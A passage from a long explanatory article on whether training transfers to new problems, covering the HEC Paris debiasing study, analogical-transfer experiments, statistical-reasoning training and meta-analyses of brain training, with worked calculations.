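odds ratio: (58.8 ÷ 41.2) ÷ (72.2 ÷ 27.8) = 1.43 ÷ 2.60 = 0.55

The odds of racing are the share of students who raced divided by the share who withdrew. Training was associated with a 45% reduction in these odds, which looks much larger than the 19% figure but comes from the same students.

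None of these calculations gives 29%, the reduction reported in the abstract of both the accepted manuscript and the published article. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, now gives 19% in the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on its website, without mentioning the change. The 29% figure still appears elsewhere, for instance in the association's news item *Debiasing Your Decisions*. The percentages of students who raced are the same in the manuscript and the published article, so the mistake seems to be in the summary of the result, not in the data.

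The 13.4-point estimate is imprecise. Its approximate 95% interval is 2 to 24 points, so the true effect could be very small or larger than any classroom average would suggest. If four more of the 182 trained students had chosen to race, the difference would not have been statistically significant on the test Sellier and colleagues used.

The study doesn't allow a proper transfer ratio, because nobody gave these students a test of confirmation bias on the kinds of problem they had practiced. However, 225 of them took questionnaires on the game's two other biases straight after the case. Trained students did better by 0.50 standard deviations on bias blind spot and 0.63 on the fundamental attribution error. A standard formula puts the racing decision on roughly the same scale:

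*d* ≈ −ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π = 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33

The effect on the unannounced decision, 0.33, was about 0.7 times one questionnaire effect and 0.5 times the other. These ratios are only a rough guide because the decision and the questionnaires tested different biases. They suggest that training affected the unannounced decision less than it affected answers to familiar questionnaires, but that the effect was not negligible by comparison.

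### Training dates instead of random assignment

Students in the study by Sellier and colleagues picked their own sessions instead of being assigned to groups at random, and the better decision makers may have picked early ones. On a three-question test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong, trained students averaged 2.44 and untrained students 2.18. The game may have caused this difference, since everyone took the test after the case, or the trained students may have been more reflective to begin with.

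Adjusting for cognitive reflection, grades, gender, work experience and command of English changed the odds ratio only from 0.55 to 0.57. The untrained group included 22 students who had signed up for a session but did not attend, and excluding them made no substantive difference.

The timetable also weakens the comparison between trained and untrained students. For 57 of the trained students, the case came 43 to 52 days after their session. The sessions were spread over only 20 days, so all of them should have been over by then, and the only untrained classmates left for comparison would have been the few who missed their session. The adjusted analyses do not include the degree program, so part of the overall difference could be a difference between programs.

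Narrower comparisons best address both worries. Sellier and colleagues looked only at students who played within a few days before or after the case. These students should be more alike than the whole sample. If students who played earlier were simply better decision makers, the gap between trained and untrained students should shrink as the window narrows.

| Comparison | Trained students who raced | Untrained students who raced | Difference in points (95% interval) |
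|---|---|---|---|
| All 290 students | 58.8% | 72.2% | 13.4 (2 to 24) |
| Played within 3 days of the case (94 students) | 48.0% | 72.7% | 24.7 (5 to 42) |
| Played within 2 days (75 students) | 48.0% | 76.0% | 28.0 (4 to 46) |
| Played within 1 day (50 students) | 50.0% | 85.7% | 35.7 (6 to 54) |
| Trained up to 11 days earlier (125), against all untrained | 56.8% | 72.2% | 15.4 (3 to 28) |
| Trained 43 to 52 days earlier (57), against all untrained | 63.2% | 72.2% | 9.1 (−6 to 24) |

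(The intervals in the first row and the last two are approximate calculations from the reported percentages.)

The gap grew instead of shrinking, which is good evidence against the explanation that better students came early. The evidence is weaker than three independent comparisons would provide, because the one-day group is part of the two-day group, which is part of the three-day group. The groups are also small. The reported percentages imply that the one-day comparison included 14 untrained students, 12 of whom raced.

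The trained students in these comparisons had played the game no more than three days before the case, so it was probably still fresh in their minds. The comparisons do the most to rule out a difference between early and late students, but they are weak evidence about what people remember weeks later.

Sellier and colleagues compared students trained up to 11 days before the case with those trained at least 43 days before it. Slightly more of the long-delay group raced (63.2% against 56.8%), but the difference was not significant, and they concluded that the effect had not weakened. That conclusion is weakly supported, because the long-delay group had only 57 students. The printed interval for the difference, −2 to 9 points, is too narrow for groups of this size, and an ordinary calculation gives roughly −9 to 22. The long-delay group was not reliably better than the untrained students either,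 as the last row of the table shows. The study therefore supports transfer over days or a week or so, but leaves open whether any of the effect lasts seven weeks.

### Less bias or more caution?

In this case, withdrawing is both the cautious choice and the one that goes against the initial hypothesis, so the game could have produced this result by making students more nervous about risk rather than better at testing hypotheses. Trained students were in fact less confident in their decisions, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

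Sellier and colleagues tested whether training had only made students more cautious by adding confidence to the analysis. The effect of training remained, but was barely significant (p = 0.047). Confidence is a poor measure of caution, though, because a very cautious person can be sure that withdrawing is right. The study also used a single case, so it can't detect overcorrection. A better test would add a second case in which the students' first impression favors withdrawing and the full data favor racing. Students who had learned to test hypotheses would do better on both cases, while students who had only become cautious would do worse on the second.

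Two coders, who didn't know which students had been trained, counted the arguments for and against racing in the students' written justifications. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They gave slightly more arguments against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, but this difference could easily be chance. Once Sellier and colleagues controlled for both counts, training no longer predicted the decision. They inferred that trained students chose to race less often because they were less one-sided in testing their hypotheses.

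This inference is weak. Students handed in their justification with their decision, and someone who has decided to withdraw will naturally write fewer reasons for racing. The two counts predict the decision so well that they are nearly another way of recording it. On a measure where 1 is perfect prediction, training alone scores 0.03, and training with the two counts scores 0.89. Sellier and colleagues warn that students may have thought of the reasons after deciding.

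According to a footnote in the manuscript, the coders also rated how much each student used temperature as an argument, and the two groups did not differ. The evidence against racing is all about temperature, so one might expect students who had learned to look for contrary evidence to discuss it more. The measure is blunt, because a student could also bring up temperature to dismiss it. Still, the write-ups are at least as consistent with trained students being less eager to argue for racing as with their having searched harder for reasons not to race.

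### One study of transfer out of twelve

Korteling and colleagues reviewed research on retention and transfer and found 52 distinct articles, 12 of which met their standards. All 12 measured retention over at least two weeks, but only one, the HEC Paris study, measured what the reviewers considered real transfer. They concluded that there is not yet enough evidence that debiasing training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life.

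The count of one partly reflects a strict definition. Korteling and colleagues excluded six articles that tested only near transfer. They also excluded research on improving decisions in general that did not set out to study a cognitive bias, including an experiment on statistical reasoning by Fong and Nisbett. Almost nobody had attempted transfer, or at least published an attempt, so the count does not mean that eleven attempts failed. Korteling and colleagues suspect that some disappointing results were never published.

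The other study of the 12 with any claim to transfer shows how hard it is to avoid reminding people of their training. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (2015), Aczel and colleagues trained 100 Hungarian students for three hours on one of two sets of biases and left another 54 untrained as controls. Four weeks later, they asked the trained students whether they remembered deciding anything differently because of the training. For a group of statistical biases, 58% of those who had practiced spotting analogies between situations said yes, compared with 32% of those who had only learned about the biases. Korteling and colleagues reject this as a measure of transfer, with good reason. The question reminds people of the training, and someone who wants to please the researcher or feel that the session was worthwhile can say yes even if no decision changed.

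Korteling and colleagues also dismiss the HEC Paris result as too small, but they misread it. They write that transfer occurred for "about 19% of their student participants" and call this a low number. The 19% is the relative drop in the proportion of students who chose to race, from 72% without training to 59% with it, not a share of all participants.

Even after the correction, the effect can still be criticized as small. The net change is 13% of all students, lower than the figure Korteling and colleagues objected to. But 28 of the 100 would have withdrawn anyway and had no room to improve, so 19%, which leaves them out, is the fairer measure of what training achieved. Neither number is the proportion of students who learned something, because a student may have weighed the evidence more evenly than before and still decided to race. The part of the criticism that still holds is that nearly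 three in five trained students made the inferior choice.

Their other objection is that students may have learned a "trick". The game teaches people to look for evidence against a hypothesis they are testing. Confirmation bias is broader and includes, for example, remembering mainly what supports one's beliefs. Someone could learn the rule for testing hypotheses without becoming less biased in general. Korteling and colleagues think this is likely because they trace biases to how the brain evolved and how its cells process information, which an hour or two of play would hardly change. They argue that if training did change the cause of the bias, researchers should be able to demonstrate transfer to many other tasks.

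Korteling and colleagues' argument is partly persuasive. One decision about one car race cannot show that a general tendency has changed, and the study's title implies more than that. But they infer too much from the scarcity of other demonstrations, since by their own count there has been only one proper test. "Trick" is also a harsh word for a rule that people apply, without a reminder, to a problem that looks nothing like the ones they practiced. Thorndike and Woodworth described someone who practiced on rectangles and learned to add a little to every first impression, and that trick also worked on triangles. A single case cannot show how many kinds of decision the rule improves, which is what matters most to anyone who wants better decisions.

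### Training and testing with a cue present

Later work has relied on the HEC Paris study more than it has repeated it. When Heerma van Voss and colleagues trained national risk analysts in the fall of 2022, they used *Carter Racing* as the group exercise. Participants filled in one version of a questionnaire before the lesson and another straight after it. The lesson was a very strong cue, since participants had just spent about 40 minutes on the bias that the questions measured.

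The improvement covered national risks as well as general questions, so the lesson was not tied to a single subject. Half of the participants took the two versions of the questionnaire in reverse order, which rules out an easier second version as the explanation. But the analysts took the training at the conference that closed their country's national risk assessment, after the work it might have improved was done. Heerma van Voss and colleagues call such training a low-cost intervention with considerable benefits for risk analysis. They cite Sellier and colleagues to connect questionnaire results to actual work.

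Forecasting tournaments come closer to actual work. IARPA, the agency that paid for the debiasing games, also sponsored a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events around the world. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported that training in probabilistic reasoning made forecasts more accurate. Forecasters learned, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average multiple estimates. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training through four years of tournaments. The training took less than an hour, and trained forecasters' error scores were 6 to 11% lower than untrained forecasters'.

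These scores, called Brier scores, are based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. In the simplest version, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Even an ideal forecaster can't reach zero on uncertain events, so a 6 to 11% improvement is not comparable with a 19% reduction in the number of people who make a bad choice.

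Unlike the racing case and the bias questionnaires, the tournaments penalize forecasters who apply a debiasing rule too eagerly, so a better score must reflect better accuracy. But the tournaments don't answer Kahneman's objection, because the forecasters had taken the lesson in order to forecast and knew that someone would score every answer. This may not matter much in a job where people make the same kind of judgment every day, because the task itself can serve as the reminder. It matters more for a manager who makes a major investment decision once a year and doesn't think of it as a test of reasoning.

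Training can also fail when people have a cue to use it. In *Ineffectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Reduce Biases in Diagnostic Reasoning* (2014), Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students to catch two errors. One was to stop looking after the first finding, as when a doctor spots one fracture and misses another, and the other was to favor a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. The students then diagnosed test cases and made no fewer diagnostic errors than students without the training. Being tested in the same study gave them some reminder of what they had learned, so a missing cue doesn't convincingly explain the failure. They may have remembered to look for a second problem but lacked the medical knowledge to recognize it.

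## When do people carry a rule of reasoning into a new domain?

To use a lesson on a new problem, a person has to recognize that the rule applies and then apply it correctly. The medical students whom Sherbino and colleagues taught to look for a second problem may have failed to apply the rule correctly, whereas Kahneman's objection to debiasing training is about recognition. A single test score doesn't distinguish between these two steps. Gick and Holyoak (1980) separated them in *Analogical Problem Solving* by giving only some people a hint that an earlier story might help.

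### The general and the tumor

Their test was a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. How can a doctor destroy the tumor and spare the tissue? One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions at once. Each ray is harmless on its way in, but their effects add up where they meet.

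Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they all have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road and has them arrive together. The story isn't about medicine, but its solution also works for the tumor.

Of the people who read no story, 8% thought of converging rays, compared with 76% of those who read the story and were told it might give them hints. The second group could look back at the story whenever they liked.

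In a new experiment, Gick and Holyoak made recognition harder by having participants memorize three stories, only one of them about the general, supposedly for a recall test. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 people solved the puzzle. Without that hint, 3 out of 15 did, and two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups recalled about three-quarters of the general's story, so forgetting can't explain the difference.

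In a third version, people memorized only the general's story. Of them, 41% solved the puzzle without a hint, and another 35% solved it after getting one.

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, put the typical rates at about 10% with no story, 30% with a story and 75% with a story and a hint. If the hint helps only with recognition, these figures give a rough estimate of how many of the people who could use the story noticed it unaided:

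share who noticed ≈ (30 − 10) ÷ (75 − 10) = 0.31

So about seven in ten of the people who were able to use the story didn't think of it. This figure may understate how often people miss such connections, because they are easier to notice when the puzzle comes straight after the story in the same session.

People notice a connection much more readily when the problems look alike. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation puzzle. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students got a new puzzle about mending the filament inside a sealed lightbulb with a laser that would break the glass at full strength. Without a hint, 81% proposed converging lasers, compared with one of 10 students whose textbooks didn't cover the radiation puzzle. Holyoak and Koh think this is most likely because a laser is far more like an X-ray than an army is.

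A surface similarity between two problems makes no difference to whether the solution works, but a structural similarity does, such as the need for several paths to the target, whether roads or lines through the body. Surface similarity mostly affects whether people think of the earlier case, while structural similarity also affects whether they can use it. In one of Gick and Holyoak's variants, the general splits his army in exactly the same way, but to stage a parade that the whole country can see. Even with the hint, only 49% of the people who read this version solved the radiation puzzle.

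### What comparing two examples adds

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, looked for ways to help people notice when problems with different surface details share a solution. They gave some participants a second story with the same solution, in which a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw their buckets of water at once, and asked them to write down how the two stories were alike. These participants were more likely to solve the radiation puzzle than people who read only one relevant story, both before and after a hint.

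Gick and Holyoak's explanation was that comparison produces a schema, a general description of a type of problem and its solution. In this case it would be something like "when one strong force would do damage, use many weak ones from different directions". Someone with the schema only has to see that the new problem fits it, while someone who remembers only the general's story has to work out how soldiers correspond to rays.

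The second story could also have helped simply by being a second story. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, therefore gave two groups of 19 people the same two stories to read and summarize, and asked only one group to describe the similarities. Before the hint, 47% of the people who had compared the stories solved the puzzle, against 16% of those who had not. After the hint, the totals were 68% and 74%. Comparison seems to have helped people recognize that the stories were relevant, and to have made little difference to whether they could use them. (The people who compared the stories had also spent more effort on them, which may account for some of the advantage.)

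The advantage disappeared when the setting changed. In the next experiment, participants spent half an hour on an unrelated study between the stories and the puzzle. Only 11% of those who had compared the stories then solved it without a hint, about what one would expect from people who had read no story. The hint raised the total to 71%, so most of them still remembered what they needed. When the puzzle came a week later in another room, 7% solved it without a hint. Since the rate had already dropped sharply after half an hour, Catrambone and Holyoak concluded that the change of context caused most of the decline.

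They got much better results by changing both the training and the puzzle. Some people answered general questions about how the goals, obstacles and methods in two stories matched. Others answered more pointed questions, such as why it mattered that the soldiers arrived at the same time, and worked on a third problem of the same kind. Half of each group then got a version of the radiation puzzle reworded slightly to say that the rays had to reach the tumor "all at once". The percentages below show how many people solved the puzzle without a hint.

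| Training | Original wording | Wording with "all at once" |
|---|---|---|
| Two examples, general questions | 10% | 10% |
| Three examples, pointed questions | 18% | 53% |

Used alone, better training did little and clearer wording did nothing. With at most 19 people in each group, this pattern fell just short of statistical significance. But in a final experiment that used both improvements and tested people a week later, 17 of 23 (74%) solved the puzzle without a hint. In the earlier experiments, no group tested after a week had done better than 23%.

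Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison during learning the best-established way to promote this sort of transfer. Stating the principle doesn't seem to replace comparison. Needham and Begg (1991) recount that people who had read a single story rarely applied it to the radiation puzzle unprompted, even when the experimenter had stated the story's underlying principle.

### One rule, from slot machines to colleges

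The radiation puzzle has one ingenious solution that few people will ever need again. Rules of statistics are more like what a debiasing course teaches, because they apply to many ordinary judgments. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught the law of large numbers, the principle that a larger random sample is likely to be closer to the population it comes from.

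The teacher used a glass urn in which 70% of the gumballs were blue and 30% red, and drew samples of 1, 4 and 25. A formula gives the typical distance between the share of blue in a sample and the true share:

typical distance = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the true share and *n* is the sample size. With *p* = 0.7, the distance is 46 percentage points for a single gumball, 23 for a sample of 4 and 9 for a sample of 25.

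In one of the test problems, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day at a gas station in Nevada. He loses on the left machine and wins on the right one. An old man who has played them for years tells him that the left machine is fair and the right one is fixed against the player. Keith decides that the old man is wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right machine pays out on 30% of plays. In four plays, Keith's chance of winning at least twice is:

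1 − 0.7⁴ − (4 × 0.3 × 0.7³) = 0.35

A fixed machine will look fair to Keith about a third of the time. Over 100 plays, the chance of winning at least half on such a machine is less than 1 in 10,000, so the old man's experience should count for far more than Keith's.

In another problem, a high school senior has to choose between two colleges using his own reactions and those of his friends. The same rule applies, with days at a college in place of plays and good days in place of wins. A student who would enjoy only 30% of days at a college still has a 30% chance of enjoying a one-day visit, while friends who have studied there for a year have sampled hundreds of days. The rule is harder to recognize here because a visit feels like getting to know the college, not like drawing one gumball from an urn. It is also a little harder to apply, since friends are a good guide only if they like the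 same things as the student.

### What a short lesson achieved

Fong and colleagues randomly divided 347 adults and high school students from suburban New Jersey into five groups. One group read four pages about sampling and watched the urn demonstration. Another read three everyday problems, each followed by an answer based on the law of large numbers. A third group did both. A fourth read only a one-sentence definition with a brief example, and the fifth had no training.

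Everyone then wrote answers to a set of problems, including 15 to which the law applied. A coder who didn't know each person's group judged whether each answer used a statistical idea and, if so, whether it used the idea well. The last column in the table below is the product of the two columns before it.

| Training | People | Answers that used statistics | Share of those that were good | Good statistical answers, out of all answers |
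|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 73 | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Worked examples | 69 | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and urn | 69 | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Rule, urn and examples | 68 | 64% | 71% | 46% |

A lesson of about 25 minutes doubled the share of good statistical answers, though more than half of all answers still did not meet that standard.

The problems were of three types. In some, chance played an obvious part, as with the slot machines. Others concerned measurable things, such as athletic results, grades or car repairs. The rest concerned personal impressions, as in the choice of college. On average across the five groups, people used statistics in 75% of answers to the problems about obvious chance, 48% of answers about measurable things and 33% of answers about impressions.

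Training raised all three rates by similar amounts. Even the group trained only on worked examples, all of which dealt with measurable things, improved just as much on the other two types of problem. On this evidence, the transfer ratio between domains was close to 1. Fong and colleagues concluded that people already have a rough, abstract version of the rule, and that teaching can improve it directly instead of one subject at a time.

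The three types of problem differed in how often people recognized that the rule applied, as with the general and the tumor. When people did think statistically, the quality of their answers didn't differ significantly between the types.

But the test made recognition easier than it would be in ordinary life. The instructions told trained participants that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. This hint was milder than Gick and Holyoak's because it didn't say which problems. People who had read only the definition also did not reliably outperform the untrained group. Still, because of the hint, the experiment is stronger evidence that people can apply a rule across domains than that they will think of it unprompted.

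Another experiment in the same paper tested students without the hint. The researchers telephoned students at home, some at the start of a statistics course and others at the end, for what seemed to be a survey of opinions about sports. Fong and colleagues report that the course improved reasoning even though nothing connected the questions with the class. But a term of statistics is much more training than a 25-minute lesson, so this doesn't show that the short lesson would also work without the hint.

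### Two weeks later

Fong and Nisbett tested how long transfer between domains lasts in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991). They taught the law of large numbers through examples from a single domain, either sports or ability testing. Participants then took a test in the same domain or the other one, either immediately or two weeks later.

Immediately after training, people did about equally well whether the test came from the domain they had trained on or the other one. Two weeks later, they did as well as before in the trained domain but significantly worse in the other, though still better than people without training. By then, the gain was partly tied to the examples used in training.

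People probably still knew the rule but had become less likely to recognize where it applied. If they had forgotten it, they should have got worse in both domains. A question about a batting average can remind someone of a lesson that used batting averages, but someone answering a question about an aptitude test has to recall the rule from the question's structure alone. Fong and Nisbett also found that retention depended on remembering the rule rather than the details of the examples, which makes it less likely that people were just copying old answers.

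A test given right after training can therefore make a lesson look independent of the subject it was taught in, even though part of the gain will later prove to depend on that subject. This experiment is one of the few that varied both domain and delay.

### Years of graduate study

A longer education gives people more chances to meet the same rule in different subjects. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* includes a problem about Catherine, who is disappointed when she goes back to restaurants where her first meal was excellent. Many people look for a cause, such as a change of chef. The statistical answer is that an exceptional meal is partly luck, so the next one will usually be worse. Scientists with doctorates nearly always give the statistical answer. That alone doesn't prove that their training is the reason, because people who already think this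 way may be more likely to become scientists.

In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett looked for changes in reasoning during graduate school. They compared first-year with third-year students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and followed some students through their first two years. The test questions were about everyday events and covered statistical reasoning, confounded variables (possible causes that occur together and are therefore hard to tell apart), and the logic of "if" statements.

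Training in psychology and medicine had large effects on statistical reasoning and on reasoning about confounded variables. Students of psychology, medicine and law all improved at reasoning about "if" statements. Chemistry students did not improve at any of these three kinds of reasoning.

The result is more convincing because the chemists did not improve. They were also able students who got two years older and took the same kind of test, so they should have improved too if age, general education or practice at the test were responsible. The pattern also fits what each field teaches, because psychologists and doctors constantly have to judge uncertain evidence about people who differ from one another, while chemists can often control the conditions and get the same result every time.

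Lehman and colleagues argued that their findings support a version of "formal discipline", the old theory that studying abstract rules improves everyday reasoning. They thought twentieth-century psychologists had rejected it on rather scant evidence. Their version is modest. Graduate study seems to have improved the kinds of reasoning that each field taught, even in subjects well outside that field, but there is no sign that it made people better at reasoning in general.

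### Courses that improved only some problems

Other kinds of training have transferred less well. In a series of experiments, Anita Heijltjes, Lara van Peppen and their colleagues explicitly taught students how to avoid biased reasoning, then had them practice on problems. The students usually improved on the types of problem they had practiced but generally not on other types, even when asked to explain their reasoning to themselves.

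These failures do not necessarily contradict the results on the law of large numbers, because Fong and colleagues kept the rule the same and changed the subject matter, while the Dutch researchers changed the type of problem. A new type of problem may require the same principle in an unfamiliar form, or it may require a principle the student has never learned. In the second case, failure provides very little evidence about whether the taught principle transferred.

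Aczel and colleagues trained Hungarian students on ten biases. They had the students compare situations that differed on the surface but involved the same bias, a method taken directly from research on analogies. The students reported on their own decisions four weeks after training, and the researchers also tested them on problems.

The comparison training helped only with biases that involve statistical principles, such as ignoring sample size. It brought no clear improvement on the others, which included anchoring, framing (deciding differently when the same facts are worded differently) and the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because one has already spent money or time on it).

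One possible reason is that statistical problems have a definite rule behind them, and comparing examples is a good way to find it. Students who compare two cases of ignoring sample size can learn to give the larger sample more weight. Comparing two cases of anchoring can show them that an irrelevant number pulls on the estimate, but not how far to move the estimate back. This can't be the full explanation, because the sunk cost fallacy also has a clear rule, ignoring what you can't get back, and training still didn't reduce it.

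In *From Bias to Sound Intuiting* (2021), Boissin and colleagues tried a much shorter training. They used the bat-and-ball puzzle, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

Many people who had fallen for the puzzle could solve new versions of it after a brief explanation of the correct answer. Their first answer was often right, even under time pressure and while they were holding something else in memory, so they were no longer relying on slow checking to correct a wrong first thought. The improvement lasted at least two months.

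This is impressive retention, but it is near transfer, because the new versions changed the objects and prices but kept the same equation. Someone could learn to solve every puzzle of this form and still judge a college by a single visit. The fast and lasting improvement also doesn't show that people learned a broader habit of checking first impressions. That habit should also help with quite different problems, which the later versions of the puzzle can't test.

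### Which conditions make the difference?

The successes have several features in common, but the evidence for each of them is uneven.

Of the possible conditions for transfer, teaching an explicit rule is the easiest to defend. People who learned about sampling with gumballs as the only example reasoned better about sports and colleges. Korteling and colleagues write that teaching people about the existence and nature of biases is not enough, and they cite Fong and colleagues among others. But Fong and colleagues taught a rule for reasoning well rather than a description of how people go wrong, and an abstract lesson in that rule improved reasoning. A one-sentence definition of the rule was not enough, though, and neither was stating the principle behind a single story about a general.

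Adding examples to the rule raised the share of statistical answers from 56% to 64%. Varied examples probably help because they show the learner what can change while the rule stays the same. The debiasing games also varied their practice problems, though nobody has isolated how much this contributed. In the radiation experiments, reading a second story did little for unprompted transfer unless people compared the two. Three stories with pointed questions produced the best results, but Catrambone and Holyoak couldn't tell whether the third story or the questions caused the improvement.

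The evidence for feedback is weaker than its popularity among trainers suggests. Most of the successful lessons gave people correct answers in some form. Catrambone and Holyoak showed participants ideal comparisons, and Fong and colleagues followed each example with its solution. But none of these experiments compared the same lesson with and without feedback. The closest comparison is between people who solved the third problem before seeing its solution and people who read it as a story. A week later, 83% of the first group and 64% of the second solved the radiation puzzle unprompted, but with only 12 and 11 people in the groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

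There is better evidence that the structure of the new problem has to be recognizable. Among people given the same three examples and the same pointed questions, 18% solved one version of a puzzle and 53% solved another that differed by only a few words. At every level of statistical training, people used the law of large numbers most when the role of chance was obvious and least when the evidence was a personal impression. A teacher can choose the rule, the examples and the feedback, but can't control how later problems will appear. Training can partly compensate by teaching people to look for the features that matter, such as how many observations a conclusion depends on.

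## Why has cognitive training produced so little far transfer?

People who are taught the law of large numbers learn a rule and are then tested on problems where it applies. Cognitive training, often sold as "brain training", has a broader aim. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define it as the use of cognitive tasks or intellectually demanding activities to raise general cognitive ability. Trainees practice a task that draws on a basic capacity, in the hope that the capacity will grow and help with everything else that depends on it.

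Most programs try to improve working memory, attention or processing speed. Working memory holds information in mind while a person uses it, as in mental arithmetic. A common exercise is the *n*-back task, in which a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. With *n* = 2 and the series K, T, K, the third letter is a match. Gobet and Sala call it near transfer if practice on the 2-back version helps with the 3-back, and far transfer if it raises scores on an IQ test.

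In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that working-memory practice could improve fluid intelligence, which would overturn much of the research on how stable intelligence is. Companies built a multibillion-dollar industry on promises of this kind. In 2014, more than 70 scientists signed an open letter saying there was no sound scientific basis for claims that brain games improve cognition, and a second group published a letter disagreeing.

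### What practice improves

In one of the largest experiments, reported in *Putting brain training to the test* (2010), Adrian Owen and colleagues tested 11,430 healthy adults on reasoning, verbal short-term memory, spatial working memory and the learning of paired items before and after six weeks of online training. They concluded that the benefits were minimal, even though, according to *Training to Improve Language Outcomes in Cochlear Implant Recipients*, the training had included the skills they tested.

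*Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016) reviews the studies that brain-training companies and their supporters cite as evidence. It reports that people improve on the tasks they practice, but that there is little evidence that they improve on distantly related tasks or in everyday life. None of the cited studies met all of the review's standards for good design and analysis.

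Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, combined 145 experimental comparisons from 87 publications and found that gains shrank quickly as tasks became less similar to the trained ones. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarizes the effect as about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks very similar to the trained ones, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic. Dividing the later figures by the first gives transfer ratios of about 0.38 for other working-memory tasks and less than 0.13 for the less similar tasks.

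Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that the studies with the largest gains in working memory did not have the largest far-transfer effects. If training worked by enlarging a capacity that reasoning depends on, far transfer should increase with those gains.

### Why the control group matters

A passive control group takes the same tests as the trained group and does nothing in between. An active control group spends that time on another activity, ideally one that is just as demanding and seems just as likely to help. The difference matters because people who spend weeks on a program they believe in may try harder on the final test, whether or not the program has changed anything else.

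Suppose that scores on a reasoning test have a standard deviation of 10 points and everyone starts at 50. Taking the test a second time adds 3 points, extra effort and confidence add 2, and the training itself adds nothing. Trainees then rise to 55, passive controls to 53 and active controls to 55:

effect against passive controls: (5 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.20

effect against active controls: (5 − 5) ÷ 10 = 0

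Comparing against a passive group removes the benefit of retesting but not the benefit of expecting to improve. Real results show a similar gap. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found an effect on adults' reasoning tests of 0.20 against untreated controls and 0.10 against treated ones. For *n*-back training, the figures were 0.26 and 0.15.

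Even the smaller effects may be overestimates. The five largest came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group, and in four of those the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's scores rose. If trainees gain one point and controls lose three, the measured benefit is four points, three of which come from an unexplained decline in people who had no training.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control. Gobet and Sala describe a laboratory in Padua that reported unusually large effects of working-memory training in older adults. Its control participants often filled in questionnaires about their lives, which is not very challenging. When other researchers compared the same training with a demanding visual-search task, they found small near transfer and no far transfer.

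The Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence* raises the question of what an adequate placebo would be, since it has to be as motivating and challenging as the real training and look as likely to help. An activity that demanding might exercise some of the same abilities as the training, and the comparison would then hide a real effect. But that effect should still show up in comparisons with passive controls, and the gains on distant tasks are small there too.

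### From 0.12 to zero

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined meta-analyses rather than single experiments. Its data included 332 samples and 21,968 participants. It covered working-memory training, video games, music lessons, chess lessons and "exergames", which combine mental tasks with physical exercise.

They estimated far transfer first from all studies as published, and then from studies with active controls only, with a correction for publication bias.

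| Training | All controls, no correction | Active controls, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 |
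| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| **Overall** | **0.12** | **0.00** |

Even the uncorrected effect of 0.12 is small and would put the average trained person ahead of only about 55% of untrained people. Near transfer from working-memory training remained after the same checks, though its size depended on the trainees' age.

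The correction for publication bias is necessary because the typical study is tiny, with about 20 people per group. In a study of that size, the difference between groups reaches statistical significance only if it is at least this large:

2.02 × √(2 ÷ 20) = 0.64 standard deviations

If the true effect is 0.12, every study that finds a significant benefit overstates it at least fivefold, and journals that prefer significant results will mostly publish overestimates. Sala and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 175 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, and almost no study has had that many. But Gobet and Sala estimate that publication bias inflates effects by only 0.05 to 0.10. They estimate the placebo effect in working-memory training at 0.15 to 0.20 at most, and found none in video-game training.

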